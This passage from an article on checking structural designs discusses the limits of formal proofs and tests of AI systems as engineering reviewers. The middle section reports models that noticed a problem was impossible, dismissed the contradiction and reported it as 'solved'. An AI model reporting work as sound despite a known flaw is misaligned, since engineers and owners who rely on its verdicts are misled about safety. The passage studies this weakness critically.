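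For the library platform, an engineer might write this requirement: in every rod, the factored weight of the platform and a standing crowd must not exceed the rod's capacity. A program could then prove it, because the factored load is 72 kN and the capacity is 74 kN. Now suppose the library holds a concert, and the crowd jumps in time with the music and pushes down with twice its weight. Each rod carries

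20 + 2 × 30 = 80 kN

and the platform falls. The proof is still correct. Jumping was missing from the specification, so it was missing from the proof. A proof about Citicorp that covered only face winds would have had the same gap. The proof would also describe a platform with four rods, even if the final drawings showed two.

A proof could still have helped at the Hyatt. If the specification had required every connection to have a stated load and a capacity at least as large, the program could not have completed the proof, because nobody had calculated the capacity of the connection that failed. The same requirement would have exposed the missing calculations for the I-35W bridge. If an opaque design had to come with such a proof, reviewers could spend their time on the list of requirements, which they can understand, instead of on the layout.

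### AI reviewers

AI systems tested as reviewers have performed very differently depending on what they had to read. The table shows how often they missed errors and how often they rejected sound work.

| What the AI systems received | Errors missed | Sound work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Worked calculations, some with one wrong step (12 of 13 models) | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| Impossible problems among ordinary ones (14 models) | 0–93% | 0–47% |
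| Construction documents (average of four models) | 41–52% | 29–35% |

The first two rows come from *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026), which tested each model on 21 worked solutions to mechanics problems, each with a planted error, and on correct versions of the same solutions. Twelve of the 13 models noticed 19 to 21 of the errors, and only one raised any false alarms. The results were more consistently good than those of the other two tests in the table, but the problems were few and textbook-style. By the rule of three, a model that noticed all 21 errors could still have a miss rate as high as about 14%.

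The models did worse at detecting that a problem was impossible. In one problem, the calculation showed that one end of a beam would lift, but the gauge reading provided showed that end moving down. Some models noted the contradiction, set the reading aside and reported the problem as "solved". Hartford's engineers had dismissed the measured sag in much the same way. Three recent models failed to reject an impossible problem a total of 12 times. In 11 of those replies, the model described the flaw and then answered a corrected version of the problem. A person reading the reply would have learned of the flaw, but a program that checked only the final status would have missed it.

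When Yang and Wang changed the answer form to let the models answer "flawed" and asked them to name the defect, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 12. But three of the four models retested solved fewer of the valid problems. Opus 5 had also rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the same 30 in earlier runs with the original form, so an owner can't rely on a single measurement of a reviewer.

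Drawings are harder for AI systems to check. *Evidence-Grounded Constraint Checking in Construction Documents* (Mushkani, Bérard and Koseki, 2026) used tasks from *AEC-Bench* (2026), in which experts had altered real drawing sets, for example by mislabelling a part or swapping a value in a specification. The four AI systems in the main test passed 52% of the faulty documents when they saw overviews of whole pages, and 41% when they saw one overview and three close-ups. In a larger test with two of the systems, close-ups made false passes slightly more common. A close-up shows small text but can hide a conflict with another page, and spotting the Hyatt's rod change required comparing two sets of drawings.

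Asking the same system again was a poor safeguard. When at least four of five runs agreed on an answer, it was wrong 43 to 80% of the time, depending on the system and the images provided. Mushkani and colleagues conclude that the systems are unsuitable for approving documents on their own. Their test mostly covered consistency between documents, not structural strength, and newer models have since come out.

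By the earlier calculation, if 10% of documents contain a serious error and the reviewer performs as it did in this test, a pass lowers the chance of an error only to between 6 and 8%. For the worked calculations, a pass would lower it to about 1% or less. An AI reviewer would therefore be much more useful to an owner if it were given full written calculations rather than drawings alone.

Part of the difficulty is reading the drawing. *Training-Free Agentic Computer Vision for Structural Component Detection* (2026) describes a system that finds structural parts and drafts a model directly from the drawings. Its developers know of no earlier system like it. The system is useful for preparing a model, but a reviewer that overlooks a beam cannot check that beam. *CivilCADBench* (2026) finds that leading models struggle with information that is in the designer's original file but lost in the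 printed drawing, so giving the reviewer the original file should help.

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) reports the opposite weakness in AI reviewers of computer chip designs, which rarely missed bugs in short pieces of hardware code but often rejected correct code. False alarms affect safety because engineers who receive many of them may stop reading the reports. The paper recommends asking for the reasoning before the verdict, and combining different models or settling disagreements by simulation instead of asking one model repeatedly.

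### Who stays responsible

Engineering bodies agree that engineers remain responsible for their work when they use AI. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) states that engineers "retain responsibility for the final decision" and must meet the same safety standards as in traditional practice. Draft guidance from Engineering New Zealand describes AI as "an assistant, not a decision-maker". IStructE's *Implementing AI in structural engineering* sets out principles for uses such as building computer models and designing structural parts, and its *Calculation models* covers language models used for calculations.

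Making an engineer responsible for a design gives them a reason to check it but not a way to do so. Gillum was responsible for the Hyatt connection, but nobody at his firm had calculated its strength. An engineer who seals a design they do not understand can still honestly certify which loads it carried in a test, which separate analyses agreed, and what measurement will make them evacuate the building.
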